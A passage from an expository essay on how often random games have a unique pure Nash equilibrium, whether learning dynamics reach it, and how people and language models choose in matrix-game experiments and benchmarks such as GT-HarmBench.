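
- About 37% of games end at their only pure equilibrium.
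- About 26% end at one of several pure equilibria.
- About 37% have no pure equilibrium and never settle.

When the order is fixed, the first two shares are close to zero in large games. The same payoff tables can therefore lead to opposite predictions, depending on timing, which the tables don't specify.

### Why a third player makes equilibria easier to reach

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) explains the success of random order by a property called connectedness. A game is connected if it has a pure equilibrium and a path of best responses leads from every other profile to every pure equilibrium. The paper proves that almost every game with a pure equilibrium is connected when the number of players is large compared with the number of actions. The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as players are added.

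A connected game can contain cycles, as almost all large games do, provided that some path of best responses always leads out of them to a pure equilibrium. A simple learning rule eventually reaches a pure equilibrium in every connected game. In each round, every player independently either best-responds to the previous round or keeps the same action, each with some fixed probability.

But connectedness also makes it harder to predict which equilibrium the players will reach when there are several. They can reach every equilibrium from any non-equilibrium profile, so knowing which of these profiles they start from doesn't rule any out.

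Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) study games with a fixed number of players and many actions in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*. As the number of actions grows, the share of games with a pure equilibrium that are not connected approaches 100% for two players, 1.32% for three and 0.002% for four.

Working backwards from an equilibrium explains these numbers. A line is a set of profiles that differ only in one player's action. Each line contains one best response, and all its other profiles lead there in one step. A pure equilibrium is the best response on all n lines that pass through it. Each of the other profiles on those lines lies on n − 1 further lines and is the best response on each with probability 1/m. When m is large, tracing back from one line therefore leads to about n − 1 new lines on average.

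This is a branching process, like a family tree in which each person has a random number of children:

- With two players, each line has one "child" on average, and such a family always dies out. Only a small part of the table leads to the equilibrium.
- With three players, each line has two on average, and the family usually grows until it covers most of the game. It dies out from a given line with probability 0.203, and from all three lines through the equilibrium with probability 0.203³, or 0.84%.

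Large games with at least one pure equilibrium have about 1.6 pure equilibria on average, and 1.6 × 0.84% gives roughly the 1.3% of games that are not connected. In three-player games with very many actions, this only slightly reduces how often random-order play from a random start settles, from 63.2% of games to 62.9%.

#### Payoffs that tie

Ties create more pure equilibria in many-player games, but they also create more traps. Amiet and colleagues had shown that, with two actions per player, random-order best responses reach an equilibrium if the probability that two payoffs tie is below about 0.68. Collevecchio and colleagues prove that, as the number of players grows, these best responses reach an equilibrium before any trap for every tie probability strictly between zero and one.

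The result holds for many ways of moving around the game, including one in which a randomly chosen player switches actions at each step, whether or not the switch raises that player's payoff. Since even aimless switching finds an equilibrium before a trap, finding one is little evidence of the players' skill. It happens because equilibria are common when payoffs tie, and with so many of them, the prediction that play will stop at one is weak.

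#### How long it takes

A rule that almost always reaches an equilibrium may still take too long to matter. Suppose a random game has 30 players with two actions each and no tied payoffs. A player who moves to a new profile is content there, but the probability that the other 29 are all content too is at most 1/2^29, or one in 537 million. The chance of reaching a pure equilibrium within a million turns is therefore at most about 0.2%, whether players move in a fixed or random order. With ten players, the limit is one in 512 per turn, and a few thousand turns may be enough.

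The forecast that 63% of large games settle applies to the very long run. It is most useful for games with enough players to be connected but few enough profiles for the players to search.

### What no simple rule can guarantee

The results for random order seem to conflict with a well-known theorem. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that if players don't use each other's payoffs, respond only to the previous round, and don't change their rule over time, no rule is certain to reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Their earlier paper, *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, had shown that rules that ignore the other players' payoffs can't guarantee convergence even when there is only one equilibrium.

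The proof of the 2006 theorem begins with a player who is already best-responding. This player cannot rule out that everyone else is best-responding too, and that the current profile is the game's only pure equilibrium. A rule that always succeeds must therefore have the player keep the same action.

Hart and Mas-Colell then construct a three-player game in which staying put keeps play from reaching the only pure equilibrium. Each player chooses α, β or γ, and the equilibrium is for all three to choose γ, which gives them 6 each. If nobody chooses γ, each player gets 4 for differing from the player before them in a circle and 0 for matching. If exactly one player chooses γ, that player gets 1, and the other two get 3 each if they differ and 2 each if they match. If exactly two choose γ, everyone gets 0.

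Suppose play is at (α, β, α). Player 1 matches player 3 and wants to change, but players 2 and 3 are best-responding and must stay. If player 1 switches to β, player 2 becomes the only one who wants to change, and the situation is the same with the roles shifted. If player 1 switches to γ, players 2 and 3 are still best-responding, so again only player 1 can move. There is never more than one player at γ, and the players never reach the equilibrium.

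The theorem is compatible with the results on connectedness because the two use different standards of success. Hart and Mas-Colell require a rule to work in every game with a pure equilibrium, so a single game like this one is enough to defeat it. Johnston and colleagues allow a rule to fail in a small share of games, and in the independent ensemble that share goes to zero as players are added. Their result is reassuring for someone who faces a random game, but much less so for someone in an interaction where each player tries to differ from the next, because such a game is a counterexample however rare it is in the ensemble.

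One of the two ways around the theorem is a rule from Hart and Mas-Colell for two-player games without payoff ties. Each player keeps their current action if it is a best response and otherwise picks any action at random. This always reaches a pure equilibrium eventually if one exists, because from any other profile the players have some chance of reaching one within two rounds. So when best responses cycle in a large two-player game, they do so because of how the players choose, not because the players lack information. But the rule amounts to searching the payoff table at random, which takes on the order of 10,000 rounds if each player has 100 actions and there is one pure equilibrium.

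Any number of players can settle on a pure equilibrium, if the game has one, by remembering two rounds instead of one. Each player repeats their action if the last two rounds were identical and the action is a best response, and otherwise chooses at random. Players can infer from the repetition that everyone may be content, which they couldn't infer from a single round. But they must first play an equilibrium twice in a row by chance. With ten players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, that takes about a million rounds on average.

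## How the games AI agents play differ from random ones

Applying the rates for random games to AI agents requires a reason to think that random games are a useful guide to real ones.

### Random games as a null model

The ecologist Robert May generated ecosystems with random interactions between predators and prey, and found that larger ones tended to be less stable. Yet many large real ecosystems have lasted a long time. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* recounts that May knew evolution had shaped real ecosystems, so they were not random. He used the random ones as a null model, a deliberately simple baseline for comparison. The mismatch led ecologists to ask what real ecosystems have that random ones lack, and they were still working on the answer 45 years later. Samuel Johnson and colleagues found one such property, which they call trophic coherence,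 and showed that random ecosystems with it are stable.

Pangallo and colleagues use random games in the same way, starting with independent payoffs and then adding constraints, such as a correlation between the players' payoffs, to see what each one changes. They have in mind settings that nobody designed to converge, such as a financial market in which traders choose among many assets. They consider it more useful to study classes of games with known special properties when someone can choose the rules and perhaps the learning algorithm, as in online auctions and internet routing.

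The comparison with May supports this method, but it is also a reason for caution about applying the argument to AI agents. Anyone who had used May's random ecosystems to forecast real ones would have expected large ecosystems to collapse. The null model was useful because ecologists could observe real ecosystems and see that the forecast was wrong. To run a similar test for AI agents, researchers would need to sample their actual interactions, write down the payoffs and count the equilibria.

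### Which games to average over

Suppose two rival shops each let an AI agent choose one of ten prices. If all we know is that there are two players with ten actions each, the independent ensemble gives a 41% chance of exactly one pure equilibrium. If we also know that the shops are in identical positions, we can use random symmetric games of that size, and the chance is 24%. If we instead treat the shops as competing for a fixed sum of money, we can use random zero-sum games, and the chance is about 0.01%. This is the reference-class problem, in which the same case belongs to many classes that each give it a different probability.

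For a whole population of interactions, the rate is a weighted average:

exactly-one rate = Σ (share of each kind of game) × (its exactly-one rate)

The mathematics of random games supplies the second factor but not the first. The following table applies two invented sets of shares to the rates for large two-player games:

| Kind of game | Exactly-one rate | Mix 1 | Mix 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent payoffs | 36.8% | 50% | 10% |
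| Symmetric | 22.3% | 20% | 20% |
| Common-interest | 0% | 15% | 40% |
| Zero-sum | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| **Weighted average** | | **22.9%** | **8.1%** |

No mix of these four kinds can produce exactly one pure equilibrium more than 36.8% of the time. But if a third of all interactions take place under rules that guarantee exactly one, and the rest follow Mix 2, the average is about 39%. That is close to the 37% for random games, but for a different reason, and it describes none of the individual kinds well.

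Choosing the shares also requires deciding how much each interaction should count. Trading agents may interact thousands of times a second, while two agents might negotiate a merger once. If every interaction counts equally, trading dominates the average. Someone worried about rare disasters would weight interactions by what is at stake and could get a very different rate.

### What makes AI interactions different

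A developer who deploys a team of agents may reward them all for the same result. Such common-interest games tend to have many pure equilibria, so a unique one is less likely than in a random game. They also tend to have no best-response cycles, so play is more likely to settle.

**Direct competition.** One agent may search a network for weaknesses while another decides which parts to guard. The defender gains if both choose the same part and the attacker gains if they don't, as in matching pennies. Competition also pushes the share of games with exactly one pure equilibrium towards zero, but in this case because large zero-sum games almost never have any.

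Two copies of one model in interchangeable roles play a symmetric game. Among random games, symmetry lowers the chance of exactly one pure equilibrium from 75% to 50% when each player has two actions, and from 36.8% to 22.3% in large games. Copies in different roles, such as buyer and seller, need not have symmetric payoffs. Copies may also respond alike, and if they always choose the same action, they can't reach an equilibrium that requires different ones. In Chicken, for instance, each player can be aggressive or play safe. Being aggressive against a safe opponent is best, and mutual aggression is worst for both. Both pure equilibria have one aggressive player and one safe one, so identical copies need some way to tell their roles apart or to randomise. Large random symmetric games have exactly one pure equilibrium with matching actions 36.8% of the time, and no such equilibrium equally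 often.

Whoever writes the rules can change the equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a fine of 3 for defecting makes cooperation the best response to either action, so the only pure equilibrium changes from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. With a fine of 1.5, defecting still gives more against a cooperator (3.5 instead of 3), but cooperating gives more against a defector (0 instead of −0.5). The game then has two pure equilibria, each with one cooperator and one defector, which makes the outcome harder to predict than with no fine.

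Good rules can also produce a clear prediction without a unique equilibrium. Suppose two agents submit sealed bids for a lamp, and the higher bidder wins but pays the lower bid. The lamp is worth 30 to the first agent and 20 to the second. Whatever the other agent bids, each agent can do no better than bid what the lamp is worth to it, so the natural forecast is bids of 30 and 20. But bids of 0 and 40 are also a pure equilibrium. The second agent gets the lamp for nothing, and the first would have to pay 40 to win something worth 30. This auction therefore doesn't count towards the share of games with exactly one pure equilibrium, although its designer has good grounds for predicting the result.

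An agent that communicates in free text has an enormous number of actions. With a vocabulary of a thousand words, it can write 10^60 different twenty-word messages. Johnston and colleagues list simultaneous debate between AI models as an example of a game with many actions. If payoffs were independent, about 37% of games this large would have exactly one pure Nash equilibrium. But two players who best-respond would almost never reach it, and a larger group could take far too long to search so many messages.

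However, independent payoffs are a poor model of games played in text, because two messages that differ by a comma will usually have the same effect. Such duplicates change the number of equilibria. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a hundred ways to word "defect", the game has 10,000 pure equilibria, all with the same result. An analyst who groups messages by meaning would count one. For free text, the exactly-one rate therefore depends partly on how finely the analyst divides the actions. A debate in which a judge declares one debater the winner is also directly competitive, which makes a pure equilibrium less likely however the messages are grouped.

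### Games that researchers have collected

Researchers can also test the null model on games they study for other reasons. For *Run the GAMUT* (2004), Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues looked through several hundred books and papers from economics, political science, computer science and other fields. They found 122 sets of games that someone had considered interesting, such as arms races, auctions, price competition and road traffic. They then wrote GAMUT, a program with 35 generators that can produce random examples from 71 of these sets.

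They found that drawing every payoff independently from a uniform distribution would produce a game from any of the 122 sets with probability zero. A set can have probability zero because it requires some payoffs to be exactly equal, as a symmetric game does, and this need not change how often there is exactly one pure equilibrium. For example, the antisymmetric ensemble also has probability zero among independent draws, but 36.8% of its large games have exactly one pure equilibrium, the same rate as in the independent ensemble.

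Nudelman and colleagues also tested how well random games predict the performance of algorithms. They had three learning algorithms play 13 kinds of two-by-two games, each game for 100,000 rounds, and compared their payoffs over the last 10,000. Which algorithm did better depended heavily on the kind of game. Minimax-Q usually did worse than WoLF, but did clearly better in the Traveler's Dilemma, a game in which two players name prices and the lower one earns a bonus. The researchers concluded that results on random games can be a bad guide to results on other games.

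The evidence on pure equilibria fits the null model better. In *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium*, Porter, Nudelman and Shoham (2005) used GAMUT to generate 100 two-player games of each kind they studied, with 300 actions per player. In many kinds, though not all, more than half the games had a pure equilibrium. With independent payoffs, about 63% of games this size would have one, so many structured games resemble random ones in this respect. Part of the resemblance may arise because GAMUT has to fill in details of each game at random.

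The equilibria Porter and colleagues found were also simple. They ran Lemke-Howson, a standard algorithm that stops at the first equilibrium it finds, pure or mixed. For each kind of game, these equilibria used on average at most 10 of a player's 300 actions, though the largest used 122. Their own algorithm, which looks for equilibria with few actions first, was faster on every kind of game they reported.

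Strongly competitive games were the exception. When the players' payoffs had a correlation of −0.9, neither algorithm solved any games within the 30-minute limit. For the paper's own algorithm, games changed sharply from easy to hard as the correlation fell from 0 to −0.3. Games with lower correlations had fewer equilibria, and in the remaining equilibria players tended to mix about half of their available actions. This suggests that interactions between rival AI agents are much less likely to have a simple, definite outcome than the results for the whole collection imply.

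These experiments measured whether a game has any pure equilibrium, not whether it has exactly one. Some games have many. GAMUT includes dispersion games, in which players want to avoid choosing the same action. In the simplest version with two players and 300 actions, every pair of different actions is a pure equilibrium, for a total of 89,700. Researchers could use GAMUT to calculate how often each kind of game has exactly one pure equilibrium, and Gambit's *Generating games with GAMUT* explains how to run it from current game theory software. They would still need to know how often AI agents meet each kind. GAMUT contains games that researchers found worth writing about, which may favour dilemmas and puzzles over routine transactions.

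### AI risks written as two-by-two games

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, come closer to AI by turning entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI, into games. The original version of their benchmark had 2,009 scenarios. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. The revised version has 1,535 scenarios, spread over six classic games. The last column of the table shows how often language models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in the original version:

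| Game | Scenarios in revised version | Pure equilibria | Best joint outcome reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 (31.9%) | 1 | 44% |
| Chicken | 379 (24.7%) | 2 | 80% |
| Stag Hunt | 317 (20.7%) | 2 | 58% |
| Coordination | 180 (11.7%) | 2 | 87% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 (9.2%) | 2 | 48% |
| No Conflict | 28 (1.8%) | 1 | 100% |

In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to make the same choice, but they disagree about which one. In No Conflict, the same action is best for both players, whatever the other does.

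Only the Prisoner's Dilemma and No Conflict have exactly one pure equilibrium, and they make up 34% of the scenarios. That is well below the 75% for random two-by-two games and the 50% for random symmetric ones. If the scenarios were a fair sample of the games AI agents play, the first premise of the argument would fail even for the smallest games.

#### Why the 34% isn't a measurement

The figure depends heavily on how Cobben and colleagues built the benchmark. They included only symmetric two-by-two games because there are few enough to classify completely and because these games separate the strategic problem from differences in power between the players. But every symmetric two-by-two game without ties has a pure equilibrium, so the benchmark excludes matching pennies and similar contests, such as those between a network's attacker and its defender.

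The choice of six games also lowers the benchmark's share of games with exactly one pure equilibrium. Half of the twelve symmetric two-by-two games in which players strictly rank the outcomes have exactly one, but only two of the benchmark's six do. The original version of the paper leaves out the other six on the grounds that they are equivalent after relabelling. However, they are made by swapping the two payoffs that players get when their actions differ, which can change the number of equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, the swap would give a lone stag hunter 2 and a lone hare hunter 0. Hunting stag would then be best whatever the other hunter did, leaving only one of the two pure equilibria.

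GPT-5.1, a language model, sorted the risks and wrote the scenarios. Of 1,612 risks, 604 counted as strategic, and each of these became about three different games on average. The same risk can therefore appear as a Prisoner's Dilemma with one pure equilibrium and as a Stag Hunt with two. The reference-class problem also arises within a single risk, because the risk's description doesn't determine its payoffs.

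Quality checks then removed 35% of the Stag Hunt scenarios but only 2% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, which raised the share with exactly one pure equilibrium from 30% to 34%. Two people who sorted 30 of the finished scenarios into the six games gave the same answer for 26. This is good evidence that the stories match their intended games, but it doesn't show that the underlying risks have those payoffs, or how often AI agents will face them. The benchmark is much better suited to testing how models behave, which is its purpose.

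#### What the models chose

Fifteen models each advised both sides of every scenario, so each effectively played against itself. Overall, they reached the best joint outcome 62% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only equilibrium is mutual defection, Claude 4.5 Opus reached mutual cooperation in 93% of scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. All the models reached the equilibrium in every No Conflict scenario. Both games have one pure equilibrium and give each player an action that is best whatever the other does, so the number of equilibria can't explain why the models always reached equilibrium in No Conflict but not always in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

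Equilibria also predicted play poorly in Chicken. Cobben and colleagues report that both sides played safe in 80% of scenarios, although either would have gained by switching to aggression. In a baseline test of eight models across all the games, the joint choice was an equilibrium 57% of the time.

Models matched their choices in 87% of Coordination scenarios, compared with the 50% expected by chance, mostly by choosing whichever option came first. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, every model did worse, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's performance fell by 52.7%. Copies of a model can thus coordinate through a shared tendency unrelated to the payoffs, but a small change in presentation can disrupt this, and two different models might not share the tendency.

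Presentation also affected choices in the games of conflict. When the researchers replaced parts of the story with explicit numerical payoffs, models chose equilibria about 6% more often and the best joint outcome about 4% less often. The unique equilibrium may therefore predict choices better when a model is given a payoff table rather than an ordinary description of a problem.

The researchers also tested designed rules by adding to the prompt a short passage about a message, contract, payment, penalty or mediator. All five raised the rate of best joint outcomes, by 13 to 18 percentage points. Payments, penalties and mediators lowered the rate of equilibrium play by 6 points. Joint outcomes can improve while equilibrium play falls if the original payoffs still define the equilibrium. A real penalty would change the payoffs, as the fine of 3 did, and could make cooperation the equilibrium.

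The models gave advice in one-off situations with two options and known payoffs. Agents that act for themselves, meet repeatedly or don't know each other's payoffs may behave differently.

### When nothing else is known

The base rate is best defended as only a starting point. The independent ensemble treats all patterns of best responses as equally likely and doesn't assume that the agents are partners or rivals. On this view, 41% is a reasonable first guess for someone who knows only that two agents have ten actions each, to be revised as they learn more.

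This defence is fair, especially for the smallest games. With two actions each, the chance of exactly one pure Nash equilibrium is between 50% and 75% in all five ensembles of games without ties, so learning how the payoffs are related changes the guess only moderately. With ten actions each, learning that the agents share all their interests lowers the chance from 41% to about 0.01%, so the 41% is of little use as a starting point once that fact is known.

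Knowing little about a game isn't a clear reason to use the independent ensemble either. Someone who knows equally little about two agents with two actions each, but assumes that each outcome is either a success or a failure for each agent, would start from a 17% chance of a unique pure equilibrium instead of 75%. And people who deploy agents usually know more than the number of actions. They can often find out whether the agents work for the same company, whether one's gain is the other's loss, and who wrote the rules.

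## Experiments with people and language models in matrix games

The second premise of the argument about AI agents is that players choose the pure equilibrium when there is only one. Researchers can test this by showing people or language models a payoff table and recording what they choose.

### People in generated games

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues ran this test with 4,673 people and 1,208 generated two-by-two games (*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, 2025). Each participant played 20 games once each, against a different stranger every time and without feedback between games. The 93,460 choices therefore show how people approach a new game before they can learn from experience.

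The researchers left out games without a pure equilibrium and added games in which neither player has a dominant action (one that is best whatever the other player does). About two-thirds of their games have exactly one pure equilibrium, compared with 86% of random two-by-two games with at least one.

They scored each theory by its "completeness". A theory scores 0% if it predicts choices no better than a coin toss, and 100% if it predicts them as well as a neural network trained on the same data. Nash equilibrium scored 22%, which is not the share of people who chose the equilibrium action. Equilibrium can point to the more popular action and still score badly, because it predicts that nobody will choose the other one. If 75% of participants choose the equilibrium action, a prediction of 100% is off by 25 percentage points, as is a prediction of 50%.

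A simple behavioural model scored 82%. It assumes that people expect the opponent to choose at random, which game theorists call level-1 reasoning, and that they dislike risk. It also assumes that they make mistakes, more often when the two actions seem about equally good:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−η × (expected utility of A − expected utility of B)))

If η is large, the player nearly always picks the action that looks better. If η is zero, the choice is a coin toss.

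Level-1 reasoning is often enough to find a unique equilibrium. A level-1 player chooses the action with the higher average payoff, which is the dominant action if the player has one. If the player has none, that choice is the equilibrium action only half the time in the independent ensemble. Both players have a dominant action in a third of the random two-by-two games with one pure equilibrium, and exactly one player does in the other two thirds. Two level-1 players who care only about expected payoffs and make no mistakes would therefore reach the equilibrium in 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of these games.

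Zhu and colleagues raised the score to 97% by letting a neural network adjust the model's parameters to each game. People made more mistakes in some games than in others, depending mainly on how high the equilibrium's payoffs were compared with other outcomes, how hard it was to compare the two actions, and how many steps of reasoning the equilibrium required. The researchers also considered the number of pure equilibria but did not name it as a key factor.

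### Four language models in 48 generated games

The closest test for AI is Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They generated 48 two-by-two games and had each of four open-weight models play every game for 50 rounds against a copy of itself. The actions were neutrally named Circle and Square. They told the model to maximise its own total payoff, showed it the payoff table and all earlier rounds, and asked for a one-word answer.

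Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured how far each pair of players' action frequencies were from the nearest equilibrium. If one player departs from a pure equilibrium in a share f of the rounds and the other in a share g, the distance is √(2f² + 2g²). It is 0 if both always choose the equilibrium action and 2 if neither ever does. They counted a game as close to equilibrium if the distance was at most 0.1. In 50 rounds, one player could depart from the equilibrium action about three times, or both players twice each, and the game would still count as close.

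By this standard, Qwen2.5-72B was close to equilibrium in 42% of the games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. The individual results in the paper's appendix give these counts for each kind of game:

| Kind of game | Games | Qwen-72B | Qwen-32B | Llama-8B | Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemmas | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other games where both players have a dominant action | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
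| Only one player has a dominant action | 12 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **All games with one pure equilibrium** | **24** | **14** | **6** | **1** | **0** |
| Two pure equilibria | 12 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| No pure equilibrium | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 24 games with exactly one pure equilibrium, the best of the four models, Qwen-72B, came close to that equilibrium in only 14. Its overall rate of 42% understates how it would do on random games, because only half of the 48 games tested have exactly one pure equilibrium, compared with 75% of random games. Weighting each kind of game by its frequency in the independent ensemble raises the rate to about 60%, though that estimate rests on only six to twelve games of each kind.

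The counts also depend on the strict threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, Qwen-72B is close to equilibrium in 19 of the 24 games with one pure equilibrium, and Llama-70B in 4. Random sampling also affects the counts, because a language model normally picks its words partly by chance. When the researchers switched this off, Llama-8B went from 1 of the 24 games to 13. Llama-70B stayed at 0, so random sampling alone does not explain its failures.

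One of the games shows how a model can miss a unique equilibrium:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 9, 7 | 2, 8 |
| **Bottom** | 4, 8 | 0, 3 |

Top is dominant for the row player, and the best response to Top is Right, so (Top, Right) is the only equilibrium. But a column player using level-1 reasoning, which assumes a random opponent, expects 7.5 on average from Left and only 5.5 from Right. With random sampling off, Qwen-72B ended at a distance of 1.41 from equilibrium, which is the result when one player always makes the equilibrium choice and the other never does. In all three of the single-dominance games where Qwen-72B was farthest from equilibrium, level-1 reasoning favors the non-equilibrium action for the player without a dominant action. It also does so in two games that the model got right, so it explains only part of the pattern.

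All four models are old and small by current standards. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and the largest of the four has 72 billion parameters. Llama-70B did worst, so size alone doesn't explain the results.

### Single choices, with and without reasoning

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested models on games drawn from the independent ensemble. They drew the eight payoffs of each two-by-two game separately from a uniform distribution between 0 and 100, asked the model for a single choice, and checked whether that choice was part of any equilibrium, pure or mixed.

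DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, chose such an action 99.5% of the time. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1-nano chose one 94.1% of the time, and Gemma-3-12B and two versions of Llama 3.1 did between 73% and 82% of the time. Without that request, these four models scored between 64% and 85%.

These percentages are inflated, because a coin toss would score 62.5%. In the quarter of random games with two pure equilibria or none, each action belongs to some equilibrium, so any answer counts as correct. In the other three-quarters, which have exactly one pure equilibrium, a coin toss is right half the time. DeepSeek-R1 chose the equilibrium action in about 99% of these games, GPT-4.1-nano with reasoning in about 92%, and the weakest model without reasoning in about 52%.

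A player who uses level-1 reasoning, which ignores the opponent's incentives, and makes no mistakes would score 87.5% on the paper's measure. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-nano with reasoning scored higher, so they must sometimes have worked out what the opponent would do. The others scored lower.

These results are compatible with the models having performed poorly in the 48 games. If both players choose the equilibrium action 80% of the time, their distance from equilibrium is 0.4, so they miss the 0.1 threshold in every game even though they usually choose correctly.

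DeepSeek-R1's result is the best evidence so far for the second premise, at least for reasoning models. But neither study tested larger games, where eliminating dominated actions often fails to find a unique pure equilibrium.

### The same payoffs in different words

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also presented one game in several ways. It was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows how often the first player cooperated when the model answered without reasoning:

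| Presentation | Llama-8B | Llama-70B | Qwen-32B | Qwen-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unnamed, same action labels | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unnamed, payoffs doubled plus one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| As above, with Circle and Square as labels | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the actions were named Cooperate and Defect, but only about half the time or less when they were named Circle and Square. Llama-8B defected when the prompt named the game, but not when the prompt presented nearly the same payoffs as a neutral task. The prompt that named the game also included a sentence saying that both players defect in equilibrium, but removing that sentence changed little.

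It is less convincing here to argue that cooperators care about fairness and so have different payoffs from those in the table. Each combination of actions leads to the same outcome under both sets of labels, so the models' "real" payoffs would have to depend on the words for the actions. An observer would then need to know the wording as well as the payoffs to predict the result.

The larger models also cooperated less when they reasoned step by step before answering. Llama-70B then defected almost every time. The two Qwen models moved most of the way towards defection on average, with large differences between runs.

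To see where the effect of the labels comes from, the researchers estimated which action Llama-8B favoured after each of its 32 layers. It favoured Defect for about the first three-quarters of the layers. The probability of Cooperate then rose to 95%, before falling to 39% at the last layer. When the actions were labelled Circle and Square, the late rise disappeared. The rise also occurred in the base version of the model, which hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, so that training didn't create it.

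Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that a word-triggered mechanism suppresses equilibrium play, "rather than missing competence". But their 48 games don't use the trigger words, and most of the models still rarely came close to equilibrium, which suggests that they may also lack competence.

Dong and colleagues found that wording also affects language models' choices in random games. They wrote 40 alternative descriptions of the two-by-two task, such as two cafes choosing prices or two airlines choosing capacity, with the payoffs stated in each. They then fitted a statistical model to a language model's choices under some descriptions and tested how well it predicted choices under another. This tests whether behaviour carries over between descriptions of the same game, not between different games.

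The loss ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means that predictions from other descriptions match choices just as well as predictions from the description itself. It averaged about 0.20 in two-by-two games. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it by 80%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.05. In games about sharing money or trusting someone with it, the loss averaged above 0.5. Reasoning reduced the loss less in these games, and increased it in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it.

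### Playing against a copy or another model

In the named Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome also depended on the opponent. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tried all pairings of their four models. Any two of the three larger models cooperated in every round, even when one was a Llama and the other a Qwen. Every pairing with Llama-8B ended in near-constant mutual defection. The larger model defected in response to its partner's defection, and both players' payoffs fell from 3 a round to about 1. Someone who had tested Llama-70B only against itself would have wrongly expected it to cooperate with Llama-8B.

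Those models were told only that they had an opponent. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other player was running the same model. The models played once, without communicating, and were instructed to maximise their own reward. The study covers about 53,000 plays, including games between teams. The two-player games had two to ten actions per player, and each model stated a probability for every action.

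The score compares the players' total payoff with three reference points:

- 0 is the total in the worst symmetric equilibrium, where both players use the same strategy.
- +1 is the highest total in the table.
- −1 is the lowest total in the table.

The score rises linearly with the total payoff between these points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual defection gives a total of 2 and scores 0, and mutual cooperation gives a total of 6 and scores +1. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the total is 5 and the score is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75.

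A positive score doesn't always mean that the players left equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag together is a pure equilibrium, but it scores +1 because the benchmark is the worse equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a positive score does mean that the players departed from the only equilibrium at least some of the time, but they may not have coordinated. With the payoffs above, two players who each choose by coin toss score 0.625.

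The two models from large AI companies, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly every kind and size of game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60. This is clearly not equilibrium play, but players tossing coins would do at least as well with the standard payoffs. Gemini's result is harder to attribute to chance. With six actions per player, it averaged 1.00, the maximum, over all the scored games, so it must have reached mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma too.

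One argument for cooperating with a copy is that two identical players who reason identically will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Each player then gets 3 by cooperating instead of 1 by defecting. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Nash equilibrium is based on a different comparison, in which one player changes action and the other doesn't. Two copies that sample their answers separately can still choose differently, so the argument's strength depends on how closely their choices match. Every model in the study received the same information about its opponent, so the scores don't show how much difference that information made.

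In the anti-coordination games, where copies need to choose different actions, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. The two company models did well even in these games, possibly because the researchers queried the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2, which would give a capable model a way to assign roles. However, according to the paper's discussion, the models had no player number to break the tie.

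Scores didn't clearly fall as the number of actions rose from two to ten. Sinishaw and colleagues preserved the structure of each kind of game as they added actions, which doesn't happen in random games. Games with more players were much harder for the models. In games between teams of two or three agents with three actions each, most open-weight models scored below 0. The researchers left the two company models out of the team games because of the cost.

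People also adjust to the kind of opponent they face. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), an overview of such comparisons, includes a study by Barak and Costa-Gomes of a guessing game won by whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average guess. Its only equilibrium is for everyone to choose the lowest number. People chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. In another study in the overview, language models guessed closer to the equilibrium than the human participants in the original experiments. A low guess can lose against opponents who guess high, so the equilibrium is a good choice only if the others are near it too.

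### Games without a pure equilibrium

When a game has no pure equilibrium, its equilibria are all mixed. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on this version of matching pennies:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

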